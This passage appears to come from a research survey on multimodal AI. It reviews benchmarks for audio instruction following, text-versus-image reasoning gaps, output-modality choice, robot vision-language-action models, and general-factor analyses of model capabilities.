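| MOSS-Audio | 8.82 | 6.32 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 8.21 | 3.88 |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 8.15 | 4.99 |
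| Qwen3-Omni | 7.99 | 5.75 |
| SALMONN | 7.50 | 4.68 |
| SALMONN, after training on varied instructions | 8.62 | 7.35 |

Audio-Flamingo-3 was among the best models at following instructions but among the worst at describing the recording accurately. When asked about emotion, such a model will write a fluent sentence that may have little to do with the voice. This resembles a mirage, except that the model did receive the recording. Its ability to follow instructions carried over to audio, but its ability to perceive audio was much weaker.

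To test models on unfamiliar instructions, Chandra and colleagues wrote 36 that differed in form from those in the benchmark's training data. Some required labelled fields or a strict data format, some set length limits or required ratings, and others assigned the model a role, such as call-centre evaluator. Each model applied all 36 to 32 recordings. Audio-Flamingo-3 scored 7.26 on instructions that required ordinary prose but only 3.34 on those that required labelled fields. MOSS-Audio scored at least 8 on every type. A model's skill with one form of instruction was therefore a poor guide to its skill with another, as is often the case in text.

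Training on varied instructions again helped mainly with the kinds of task it covered. For SALMONN, it raised the share of descriptions judged to follow the instruction from 58.5 to 75.0 per cent on the six aspects of speech included in the training. On the 36 unfamiliar instructions, the average for each type changed by less than one point, and it fell slightly for two of the five types.

The scores are approximate. The automatic judge passed only 71.3 per cent of the benchmark's own reference descriptions as following instructions, but 82.8 per cent of MOSS-Audio's. The scores for agreement with the records are better supported, because listeners who compared pairs of descriptions agreed with the judges' preference 85.9 per cent of the time.

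All the instructions were in writing, so this benchmark doesn't show whether models answer spoken questions less well than written ones. A fair comparison would need three versions of each question: the typed original, a recording, and the model's own transcript of the recording. A lower score on the transcript than on the original would mean the model had misheard something. A good score on the transcript but a poor one on the recording would mean it could hear the words but reasoned less well from sound. Comparing only typed and spoken scores would not separate these two causes.

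### Human variation and progress over time

People's performance also depends on presentation. Most chess players would find a position much harder to judge from a line of letters and numbers than from a board. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a chemist may prefer a structural diagram to a string of symbols, but point out that the chemist could sketch the molecule from the string and work from the sketch. The results in *SEAM* would be easier to interpret if people had been scored on both notations under the same conditions.

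This defence is weaker for pictures of typed text. A typed question and a clear screenshot of it look the same to someone reading from a screen, so people don't ordinarily show an inconsistency like GPT-5-mini's on REST. A person might reasonably trust a scanned document more than a typed note, but Lee and colleagues used pictures of plain black text on white, which gave no reason for extra trust.

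A different reply is that the gaps are temporary. The next table compares older and newer models from the same developers.

| Test | Model | Text | Image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REST (MMLU questions) | GPT-4o-mini | 84.4 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| REST (MMLU questions) | GPT-5-mini | 89.3 | 87.8 | 1.5 |
| *SEAM* | GPT-4o-mini | 55.5 | 41.1 | 14.4 |
| *SEAM* | GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 65.3 | 13.4 |
| *SEAM* | GPT-4o | 63.5 | 48.2 | 15.3 |
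| *SEAM* | GPT-5 | 80.4 | 63.2 | 17.2 |
| *SEAM* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.5 | 56.0 | 10.5 |
| *SEAM* | Claude 4 Sonnet | 80.8 | 54.5 | 26.3 |

For pictures of typed text, the gap between text and image performance nearly closed from OpenAI's older small model to its newer one. On *SEAM*, the newer model scored over 20 points higher than the older one in both formats, so the gap hardly changed. Between the two Claude models, the gap more than doubled because the newer one was much better with text and slightly worse with images. If reasoning skill transferred freely between formats, an improvement in text should have brought a similar one in images. That apparently happened with OpenAI's models but not with Anthropic's, so progress in text does not reliably carry over to images.

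All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the 2026 results show a less clear trend. On the dataset where Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly preferred pictures, GPT-4o followed a pictured passage 11.6 points more often than a typed one, and the much newer GPT-5.4 10.8 points more often. On the other dataset, the difference went from 7.6 points in favour of typed passages to 2.5 in favour of pictured ones. A current frontier model might also have closed the gaps on *SEAM* and *BabyVision*, but a higher text score would not be enough to show it.

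## Can models be instructed to produce any kind of output, or to act?

The image and sound tests described so far nearly always required an answer in text. Many requests call for something else, such as a picture, a spoken reply or a robot's movement. The model then has to work out what kind of output the user wants and have a way to produce it.

### Choosing the right kind of output

*Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) introduces a benchmark from Meta that tests both. It has 893 prompts and covers five modalities: text, images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs and spreadsheets. A prompt can supply up to three of these and call for up to three in reply. In 475 prompts, the input and output each use one modality, while the other 418 combine several in the input, the output or both. The prompts are meant to make the right kind of output clear without naming it.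 For example, one user wants the model to talk him through an omelette recipe as he cooks, which calls for audio.

Each prompt comes with written criteria for judging the content of the reply. But the five models that Patel and colleagues tested returned so little apart from text that the main result is a simpler measure, the Modality Presence Score. It ignores quality and compares the modalities in the reply with those the prompt calls for. Precision is the share of returned modalities that the user wanted, and recall is the share of wanted modalities that the model returned. The score for a prompt combines them as

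F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a user asks how to make chocolate chip cookies and wants a list of ingredients and a tutorial video. If the model returns only the list, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The same reply to someone who wanted only the video would score 0. A model's overall score is its average F1 over all prompts, here multiplied by 100.

| Model | Presence score | Prompts with every wanted modality (%) | Prompts the model could not take in (%) |
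|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 27.2 | 20.3 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.4 | 18.6 | 8.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.3 | 12.0 | 36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 37.0 |

Precision was above 99 per cent for every model, so the low scores come almost entirely from missing outputs. The models could not have supplied most of these. Only GPT-5.4 could return images, and none could return audio or video, although a link to a suitable existing video also counted. Claude Opus 4.6 could not accept audio or video either, and models scored zero on prompts they could not accept. Dividing each score by the share of prompts the model accepted gives about 50 for GPT-5.4 and between 25 and 30 for the other four. Although the accepted prompts differed between models, Claude's last place seems to result more from the inputs it could not accept than from its choice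 of outputs.

In a second experiment, Patel and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tools for generating images, audio and video. The models produced 71 per cent of the wanted outputs, or 76 per cent excluding documents, which they had no tool to make. The figure in the first experiment was about a quarter. The researchers warn against comparing the numbers directly, because two of the three models were new and the settings differed. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that many outputs were missing because of how the products were designed. A model without an audio tool may infer that a user wants to hear something but be unable to provide it.

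The tools did the generating, however, so this experiment shows that a model can often choose a modality and describe the output needed, not that it can produce that output itself. Human annotators and an automatic judge each considered only 50 to 60 per cent of the outputs correct, and they agreed on 70.8 per cent. In a small sample of disagreements, the outputs that people rejected and the judge accepted were mostly edits that departed from the user's original picture or video. This may have happened because the tools accepted only a written prompt. As with the terrier in a red hat, a generator can't preserve details that the description leaves out.

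### Visual tasks as pictures and videos

A single type of output can serve many tasks if users can describe the format they need. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's video generator Veo 3 a written instruction and a picture to use as the first frame, then examined the eight-second video it produced. To find the edges in a photograph, for instance, they asked for a video in which the edges turn into black outlines and the objects fade away.

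They tried 62 tasks twelve times each, from removing blur to rolling a burrito, and judged the results themselves. They also measured performance on seven tasks, four of which appear below.

| Task | Veo 3, best of ten attempts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Finding edges (score out of 1) | 0.77 | 0.90 for a specialised program |
| Colouring in separate objects (overlap with the correct areas, out of 1) | 0.74 | 0.73 for the image editor Nano Banana |
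| Lining up all the animals in a picture | Up to 93% | About chance for Veo 2 |
| Moving a circle through a 5 × 5 maze | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |

Counting the best of ten attempts makes a model look more reliable than it is. If all the mazes were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that solved a maze one time in seven would solve 78 per cent of them within ten attempts. Veo 3 also did worse than chance on visual analogies that required reflecting or rotating an object, though it could complete those involving a change of colour or size. When the task was to make a random pattern symmetrical, its score differed by 64 percentage points between the best and worst wordings of the prompt.

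Veo 3 may not have solved all the problems itself, because Google's software has a language model rewrite each prompt before Veo receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that the language model probably solved the sudoku puzzles. For mazes, symmetry and robot navigation, they checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably find the solution from the picture alone. The tasks may also not have been entirely new to Veo. Nobody trained it specifically to solve mazes, but its training videos may well include people solving them.

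Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) similarly tested an image generator in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*. They instruction-tuned Google's Nano Banana Pro by mixing a small amount of data on visual tasks into its original training data, and called the result Vision Banana. The model learned to return pictures that a program can convert into measurements. For example, if a user asks it to colour a skateboard pure yellow, the program can find the skateboard by selecting the yellow pixels. When the task is to estimate distance, the colour of each point represents how far away it is.

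Vision Banana matched or beat specialised models on several benchmarks. In street scenes, its average overlap with the correct regions was 69.9 per cent, compared with 65.2 for SAM 3, a model built to mark out objects. A model trained on that set of scenes reached 84.2. People liked Vision Banana's ordinary pictures about as much as the original model's, so the new training had not displaced its ability to make them.

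Gabeur and colleagues call these comparisons zero-shot because they left the benchmarks' own data out of training. But they trained the model on the same kinds of task, so this is a weaker form of generalisation than doing a task from a description alone. *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners* (2026) gives better evidence of the stronger form, because it tested image editors that had no such training. The task was to estimate the direction each visible surface faces. On photographs of rooms, one editor, FireRed-Image-Edit, had an average error of 17.69 degrees, almost the same as Vision Banana's 17.78. Learning to edit images had evidently taught it a lot about the shapes of objects, much as pretraining on text seems to give language models most of the abilities that later tuning brings out.

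Specialised models keep some advantages over general image generators. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) reports that they gave sharper depth estimates, though the general generators were better at marking out objects in manga and other stylised pictures. The specialised Depth Anything V2 was also faster, processing 828 pictures a minute on one graphics processor, while GPT-Image-2 processed about 1.5 through its online service. GPT-Image-2 would be too slow for a robot that has to judge distances many times a second.

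### How actions become outputs

To control a robot, a model has to produce precise numbers quickly and keep adjusting them. DeepMind's Gato (2022) was an early attempt to combine this with other modalities. Its software turned text, pictures, button presses and joint movements into tokens, and a single transformer with 1.2 billion weights learned to predict them across 604 tasks, including captioning pictures, playing Atari games and stacking blocks with a robot arm. The software divided the range of joint movements, from −1 to 1, into 1,024 equal bins, each about 0.002 wide, and used the bin number as the token. Gato's developers usually specified a control task by giving the model part of a demonstration, so Gato did not show that a robot could take on new tasks from written instructions.

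Vision-language-action models start from a model already trained on pictures and text, so that a robot can use what that model learned about objects and words. *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (Sa, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of adding actions. Developers can represent actions as tokens and have the model predict them like words, as Google did with RT-2 in 2023. They can attach a separate network, called an action head or action expert, that takes the model's hidden states as input and outputs movements. Or they can use the model as a planner that passes simpler commands to another controller.

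Many recent models produce actions in chunks. A robot with two seven-jointed arms and two grippers needs 16 numbers for each step, so a chunk of 50 steps contains 800 numbers. Predicting a whole chunk at once makes movement smoother, and the large model doesn't have to run at every step. But a robot executing a long chunk may react slowly when something moves unexpectedly.

An action head often produces these numbers by flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. In training, the software mixes the correct action with random noise:

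mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × action

where t is between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict the difference between the action and the noise. Suppose that the correct position for a joint is 0.2 and the noise is 0.8. At t = 0.5 the mixture is 0.5, and the network should predict −0.6. To produce a movement, the software starts from noise and follows the network's predictions in small steps. If it starts at 0.8, four steps of −0.15 take it to 0.2.

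The way a model represents actions affects its performance even when the rest of the model is unchanged. In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of one vision-language model to control a simulated two-armed robot. The version that chose actions from a fixed set of bins succeeded in 18.3 per cent of attempts, while the version that used flow matching, which generates continuous values, succeeded in 30.4 per cent. A model may therefore interpret a request correctly and still fail because its action tokens are too coarse for the movement.

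### Do robots follow unfamiliar instructions?

A robot can appear to follow instructions without using them. If a cup is the only movable object on a table, a model can ignore the words "pick up the cup" and still succeed. Robot training data make this more likely, because a recording may contain hundreds of camera images and movements but only one sentence of instruction. Some models succeed more than 98 per cent of the time on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, but this is weak evidence of how they would respond to different instructions in the same scenes.

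Wilcox and colleagues therefore put several objects in every scene, so that more than one task was possible. They define the language-following rate as

L = S / (S + D)

where S is the rate at which the model completes the requested task and D is the rate at which it completes a different one. If a robot does the right task in 50 of 100 attempts, a wrong task in 10 and nothing in 40, its success rate is 50 per cent and its language-following rate is 50/60, or 83 per cent.

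The next table compares two models on the two-armed robot. Wilcox and colleagues trained π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on 6,833 demonstrations of the benchmark's training tasks. GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose model, had no such training and moved the arms by calling software tools.

| Test | π0.5: success | π0.5: language following | GPT-6.1-Sol: success | GPT-6.1-Sol: language following |
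|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks from training | 68.7 | 92.9 | 41.2 | 73.2 |
| Different arm or direction | 70.5 | 89.1 | 41.8 | 69.7 |
| New examples of familiar objects | 48.1 | 74.0 | 43.9 | 65.8 |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 37.5 | 80.1 | 34.7 | 74.3 |
| New kinds of object | 18.6 | 28.7 | 52.4 | 79.5 |

π0.5 had the most trouble with new kinds of object. Its two rates imply that it completed the wrong task in about 46 per cent of attempts, more than twice as often as the right one. It could still control the arms, but it usually moved an object that the instruction had not named.

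The test of new combinations includes familiar actions with new pairings of objects and longer tasks that join two steps, such as moving one object and then another. The share of attempts in which π0.5 completed no task rose from about 26 to 53 per cent, while the implied rate of wrong tasks rose only from about 5 to 9 per cent. Wilcox and colleagues point out that attempts with no completed task are ambiguous, because the robot may have misunderstood the instruction, or it may have understood and then dropped something.

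GPT-6.1-Sol did no worse with unfamiliar objects, as one would expect if it learned about objects from broad training rather than robot demonstrations. The mix of tasks may partly explain its higher score on them. On the familiar tasks, it succeeded 64.1 per cent of the time at picking up and placing objects, but only 26.5 per cent at passing them between arms and 13.1 per cent at handling things with moving parts, such as doors.

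More varied training did not help as it had with text. Wilcox and colleagues added demonstrations of 736 more tasks to the training of three models, keeping the total amount of training the same, and found no consistent improvement. On the single-armed robot, π0.5's success rate with new kinds of object went from 26.4 to 23.0 per cent, which was not a significant difference. The added tasks used the same actions with different objects, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from new kinds of action. All these results come from simulation, though the models ranked in broadly the same order when people compared them on real robots.

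Changing the order of training may help more. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that an action head trained from scratch learns to predict movements from the camera images and makes little use of the instruction. They first trained the head on images and movements alone, so that it learned which movements were possible, and then added instructions so that it learned to choose among them. In one test, the scene was the same as in the training task, but the instruction named a different object. OpenVLA and an earlier model, π0, never succeeded, and π0.5 succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time in any group of tasks. The best version of the new method succeeded in 12 to 62 per cent of attempts, depending on the group, which is a substantial improvement but still far from reliable.

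### Understanding an instruction without acting on it

Robots can also fail when the task stays the same and only the wording changes. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained models on ten tasks with standard instructions and then tested them with reworded instructions. Success rates fell from 93.0 to 73.6 per cent for π0.5, from 98.2 to 46.8 for VLA-Adapter and from 72.0 to 4.5 for SmolVLA.

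The models still retained some information about the task when instructions were reworded. For each reworded instruction, Yin and Zhang compared the model's planned movements with those it would have made under each of the ten standard instructions. For VLA-Adapter, the closest match was the correct task in 67.5 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent by chance. They then ran the model on a reworded instruction but replaced its language features, just before the last block of the action network, with those the standard wording would have produced. This raised the success rate from 60 to 96 per cent. The rewording had changed these features in a way that the action network could not handle, even though they still identified the task.

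The same separation appears in world action models, which predict future video frames and the robot's movements together. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, tested them on familiar scenes with new goals. One model, OpenWAM, followed the new instruction in only 5.1 per cent of attempts and did the task it had learned for that scene in 80.9 per cent.

Ji and colleagues suggest that two signals compete inside the model, one for the object it is used to handling and one for the object in the instruction. To isolate the second, they compared the model's hidden states for the same picture under two instructions, such as "pick up the red cup" and "pick up the green cup". The instruction signal was the part of the hidden states that moved from one cup to the other when the instruction changed. Strengthening it, without further training, raised success from 3.8 to 53.0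 per cent on tasks that involved picking something up. This is good causal evidence that the information was present but too weak to determine the movement. The failure resembles that of the patients with prefrontal damage who understood instructions but could not carry them out, though the causes are very different.

The researchers also trained the model to use this signal. They showed it recorded scenes with alternative instructions and had it learn to mark the object each instruction named, without giving it demonstrations of the new movements. OpenWAM's success rate on the alternative instructions rose from 5.1 to 65.1 per cent, while its success rate on the original tasks fell slightly, from 94.0 to 89.2 per cent. Much of the improvement carried over to scenes left out of this extra training, where the model succeeded 49.6 per cent of the time.

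A test on a real robot shows how strong the habit can be. Three world action models learned to press a red button, with green and blue buttons also on the table. When told to press green or blue, two of the models never did so in ten trials, and the third succeeded in four. After the extra training, all three succeeded every time. They could already perform the movement but had lacked a reliable connection from the word to the button. However, ten trials on such a simple task are not much evidence about household robots. One of the three models, LingBot-VA, also became worse at grasping in simulated object-placing tasks after this kind of training. Its rate of valid grasps fell from 95.2 to 64.4 per cent.

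### One model across several domains

These robots only had to move objects, whereas a general agent should also answer questions and use software. Guruprasad, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) tested three models on all these kinds of task in *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their benchmark, MultiNet v1.0, includes recognising objects, answering questions about 3D scenes, calling software functions, controlling robots and playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks must cooperate.

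GPT-5 gave the most correct answers on the language and vision tasks but struggled with Overcooked, questions about 3D scenes and function calling. For function calling, Guruprasad and colleagues cite a score of 37.38 per cent from a public leaderboard. Magma, a model designed for both digital and physical tasks, often gave the wrong type of output, such as coordinates when the question asked for a label. The robot model π0 scored near zero on language tasks and kept repeating the fragment "increa".

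Guruprasad and colleagues may go too far in interpreting π0's result as a catastrophic loss of language ability after training on actions. π0's developers had disconnected the part that produces text, so the researchers put π0's weights into the original language model and used that model's output component. Training on actions could have changed the hidden states enough that this component no longer fitted them, even if much of the knowledge remained. In Yin and Zhang's experiments, a mismatch of this kind made a robot fail at tasks it could still identify. The π0 result still shows that adding one modality can make another unusable unless developers take care to preserve it.

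Researchers can use video games to test whether an agent can act on instructions, without having to deal with the mechanical difficulties of a robot. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, uses a Gemini model to play 3D games from the screen image. DeepMind reported that it could carry out instructions in some games it had not trained on. But many games share conventions, such as collecting wood to build things, so success in new games is weaker evidence of generality than success with an unfamiliar kind of control would be.

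### Any modality "in principle"

These models can arguably handle any sensory or motor modality in principle, because a transformer works on lists of numbers. Microphones, cameras and robot joints all produce or accept numbers, so developers can connect any of them to a transformer. Gato and the vision-language-action models show that this works for robots, and nothing about a transformer seems to exclude a sensor for smell or a hand with twenty joints.

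This is better evidence of what developers could build than of what users can get from an existing model by asking. For example, no instruction can make Claude Opus 4.6 accept audio input. A model that can control one robot may also be unable to control another with a different body. Magma's action head produces seven numbers, which suits a robot arm, so Guruprasad and colleagues could not use it to control a four-legged robot with twelve joints. Similarly, Sa and colleagues note in their review that robot models could in principle accept instructions in any language their tokenizers support, but that developers had trained and tested all of them only in English.

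Text partly solves this problem, because a prompt can describe a new output as a list of numbers. For the four-legged robot, Guruprasad and colleagues told Magma which number controlled which joint and gave it the minimum, maximum and average for each. They gave GPT-5 similar descriptions of robot controls. GPT-6.1-Sol controlled two robot arms through written tool calls and succeeded in 42.8 per cent of attempts overall, without any robot demonstrations from the benchmark. A user can therefore extend a model to some new motor tasks by description alone, if software converts the text into movement.

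The approach should work best when the robot can pause between movements and the important facts are easy to put into words. Catching a falling glass leaves the model no time to write out numbers, and tying a shoelace depends on how the lace pulls and bends. Sa and colleagues note that vision-language models recognise objects but can't predict contact forces or how materials deform. For tasks like these, developers would probably have to supply sensors and a lot of practice, which is how they have extended models to most other modalities so far.

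## Does success on many tasks show one general ability?

Language models follow new instructions, work with pictures and sound, and control robots to some extent. They might do all this with a single general ability, or developers might have given them many separate skills. Test scores can help answer this question, but researchers use them to measure breadth in three ways that can lead to opposite conclusions.

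The simplest measure is a model's average score, which depends heavily on the choice of tasks. A model that scores 90 on essays and 30 on robot control averages 60 on a test with equal numbers of each, but 84 on a test that is nine-tenths essays. Another measure is evenness, meaning whether a model can do nearly everything up to some level of difficulty. Researchers can also look at correlation, or whether the models that do well on one task also tend to do well on others. Unlike the first two measures, correlation requires a group of models. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns*, stresses that a correlation depends on both the tests and the group that took them.

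### Success plotted against difficulty

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, propose a way to measure evenness. They plot a curve of the share of tasks that a system solves at each level of difficulty, ψ(h), where h is the difficulty. The system's capability is the area under the curve:

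Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

They then calculate a quantity that gives more weight to success on harder tasks, and use it to define the spread:

M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Generality is 1/S, where S is the spread. If a system solves every task up to difficulty c and none beyond it, Ψ is c and M is c²/2, so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. If the system instead fails some easy tasks and solves the same number of harder ones, M rises and generality falls.

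For example, suppose ten tasks have difficulties from 1 to 10, and each represents a band of difficulty one unit wide, so task 1 covers 0 to 1 and task 2 covers 1 to 2. System A solves tasks 1 to 5. System B solves tasks 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Both solve half the tasks and have a capability of 5. For A, M is the sum of the midpoints of its five bands, 0.5 + 1.5 + 2.5 + 3.5 + 4.5 = 12.5, and the spread is √(25 − 25) = 0. For B, M is 0.5 + 2.5 + 4.5 + 6.5 + 8.5 = 22.5, and the spread is √(45 − 25), or about 4.5. A system with a 50 per cent chance of solving any task, however hard, would have a spread of 5, so B is only slightly more general than that.

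Generality matters to users because it makes a system predictable. A user who knows that A has a capability of 5 can expect it to complete a task of difficulty 4 and fail one of difficulty 7. The same predictions would be wrong for B, which would fail the first task and complete the second.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to 48 people and 12 computer programs working out letters in a series. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions solved some difficult series and had high capability, but they missed easy series with other patterns. They had lower generality than most of the people.

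A person can perform evenly across tasks even when the group's scores on those tasks correlate only weakly. When 496 people solved a set of mazes, no single factor explained more than 12.3 per cent of the variance in their results, yet some individuals were very general. A group whose scores correlate strongly can also include a few extreme specialists.

The measure's main weakness is that someone has to decide how difficult each task is. Some tasks have a natural scale of difficulty, such as the number of smells a rat has to remember, but many tasks people give language models do not. Ranking tasks by how many people fail them makes the leading models of late 2025 look very uneven, since they answered university-level questions but did worse than six-year-olds at following a tangled line. If tasks were ranked by how many other models fail them, line-following would count as hard, and the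 same models would look more even.

### The general factor

To study how benchmark scores correlate, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They look for a single dimension, or factor, that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If every model that was good at maths was equally good at coding and science, one number per model would reproduce the whole table.

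The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a general factor, g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) states that a single component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in people's scores.

Analyses of language models have found even larger shares. One of the largest is Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), whose results Krakauer summarises. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh analysed newer benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). Krakauer followed a smaller set of models over time.

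| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, all models with complete scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, the same after removing the trend over time | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| Krakauer, models since September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

These percentages are not directly comparable, partly because the main component's share of the variance tends to fall as researchers add tests. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, that share is 60 per cent with five tests and 55 per cent with ten. A wide range of ability among the models can also raise the share, just as spelling and arithmetic would correlate very strongly in a group of six-year-olds and adults. Krakauer's 19 models range from Llama 2 70B Chat, released in July 2023, to the much stronger o1-preview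 and DeepSeek R1.

Krakauer's results can also be expressed as an effective number of dimensions. His analysis of the five benchmarks gives five eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each component explains: 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. The formula is

d = (sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of their squares)

This gives 25.3/20.4, or about 1.2. The result can range from 1, if the five benchmarks are perfectly correlated, to 5, if they are uncorrelated. By this measure, the models differed almost entirely along one dimension. Krakauer reports 1.23 for the full set, but elsewhere he says the figure for these benchmarks rose to 1.9 as reasoning models arrived. The 1.9 figure doesn't fit the eigenvalues he published for all 19 models, which include the reasoning models.

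### Has the factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then declined as developers began to specialise. On four benchmarks, it explained 92 per cent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent among seven from the following six months, and 64 per cent among the four since September 2024. He acknowledges that four models are too few for a statistical test. Their scores can vary in at most three independent ways, so the largest component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks were unrelated. The earlier drop from 92 to 80 per cent is also based on small groups of models.

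He also tested for a second factor. He shuffled the scores on each benchmark 10,000 times, which destroys any real correlation, and kept a factor only if its eigenvalue was larger than 95 per cent of the corresponding shuffled ones. On the five benchmarks, the first eigenvalue, 4.50, was well above its threshold of 2.06, but the second, 0.35, was far below its threshold of 1.48. This is weak evidence that a second ability is absent, because the five eigenvalues must add up to about five. With the first at 4.50, the other four could total only about 0.5, so no second factor could have reached the threshold.

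Krakauer then subtracted the general factor from the scores and found that seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that, apart from the general factor, models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself would produce this pattern. The five benchmarks have almost equal weight in the factor, so each model's five remaining scores add up to about zero, and a high score on one benchmark has to be offset by low scores on others. If the remaining scores varied equally on all five benchmarks, the average correlation would be about −0.25.

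The correlations that stayed positive after the subtraction are more informative, because the subtraction tends to push correlations down. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school mathematics correlated with coding at 0.53. This suggests two clusters of related skills, though both figures are uncertain with only 19 models.

### Does a common factor have a common cause?

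Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether success on many tests shows one general ability in people. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern in test scores, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes the pattern. Almost everyone accepts that the pattern exists. Those who believe in an underlying capacity point out that quite different sets of tests produce g factors that correlate above 0.95, and that g predicts how well people do at school and at work.

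In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose people have 100 small, independent skills, and each test draws on a random 75 of them. Two tests will share about 56 skills on average. If every skill matters equally, the correlation between the tests will be about 56/75, or 0.75. A single factor will then account for roughly three-quarters of the variance, even though the skills are all separate. Haznitrama and colleagues found a factor of about that size in their analysis. Later theories explain the general factor by mental processes that overlap between tests, or by abilities that help one another develop.

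Another obvious reason language models might show a common factor is that newer models are better at almost everything, so scores on any two benchmarks rise together. To allow for this, Krakauer estimated how scores on each benchmark rose with release date and analysed only the differences from that trend. All ten correlations were still positive, and the main component still explained 77 per cent of the variance, so progress over time is only part of the explanation. But release date is a crude control, since models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and in the computation used to train them. More computation tends to improve all of a model's scores, whether it strengthens one general ability or many separate ones.

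Models also learn from much the same text. If one developer's collection has more textbooks than another's, its model may do better in mathematics, law and medicine without having a better general method of reasoning. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers look at, and prepare for several at once. This preparation raised scores in experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, and a developer that does more of it will have a model that scores higher on all these benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac themselves preferred to call what they measured "achievement". Krakauer reports that they found it similar to accumulated knowledge in people and saw little evidence of an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

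A common mechanism is still possible. Most of these models are transformers trained to predict text, and the mechanisms for inferring a task from a prompt could contribute to success on every benchmark. But a table of scores isn't enough to distinguish this possibility from Thomson's.

A general factor also describes only how models differ. All leading models write grammatical English, so a grammar test would give them nearly identical scores and contribute almost nothing to the factor, however important grammar is. A task that every model fails would also contribute almost nothing. A general factor could therefore explain nearly all the differences in a set of models' scores even if every model lacked some ability that people consider basic.

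### Instruction following, images and sound

Models that score higher on instruction following also tend to score higher on other benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed ten benchmarks, including IFBench, the test of unfamiliar constraints. IFBench's loading, or correlation with the general factor, was 0.861, so the factor accounts for about 74 per cent (0.861²) of the variation between models on IFBench. The other loadings ranged from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard expert questions, to 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. If the general factor is the only thing that IFBench and GPQA Diamond have in common, their correlation should be about 0.81 (0.861 × 0.943).

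A model's science score is thus a good guide to how well it will meet unfamiliar constraints, but improving one ability may not improve the other. Goldstein and colleagues trained a model in a way that greatly improved its score on their own benchmark but barely changed its scores on IFBench and two other tests of instruction following. This doesn't refute a common mechanism, since such narrow training might not affect a shared ability. It shows, however, that skills can correlate across models even when training a model in one does little for the others.

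There is much less evidence on images, because neither Haznitrama and colleagues nor Krakauer included image benchmarks in their factor analyses. Haznitrama and colleagues did give ten models text and image versions of three tests adapted from neuropsychology. In the first, a model sees a grid of patterns with the last one missing and chooses the pattern that completes it. In the second, it searches boxes for hidden tokens, and in the third, it sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. The models' combined scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks, only one of which used images.

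The image version of the pattern test was an exception, because a model's general score was a poor guide to how well it would do there (the correlation was only 0.09). Averaged over the seven types of pattern, the open model Qwen3-VL answered 49 per cent correctly, Gemini 3 Pro 40 per cent and GPT-5 28 per cent. Guessing would score 12.5 per cent, and people average 81 per cent. On a text version of the same kind of problem, GPT-5 answered 54 per cent correctly.

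However, ten models are too few to show that the two abilities are unrelated. With that sample size, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Several models also scored close to what guessing would give, so chance must have influenced their ranking. Still, the results on *SEAM* suggest that image skills vary partly independently of text skills, since the newer of two Claude models was much better with text but slightly worse with images.

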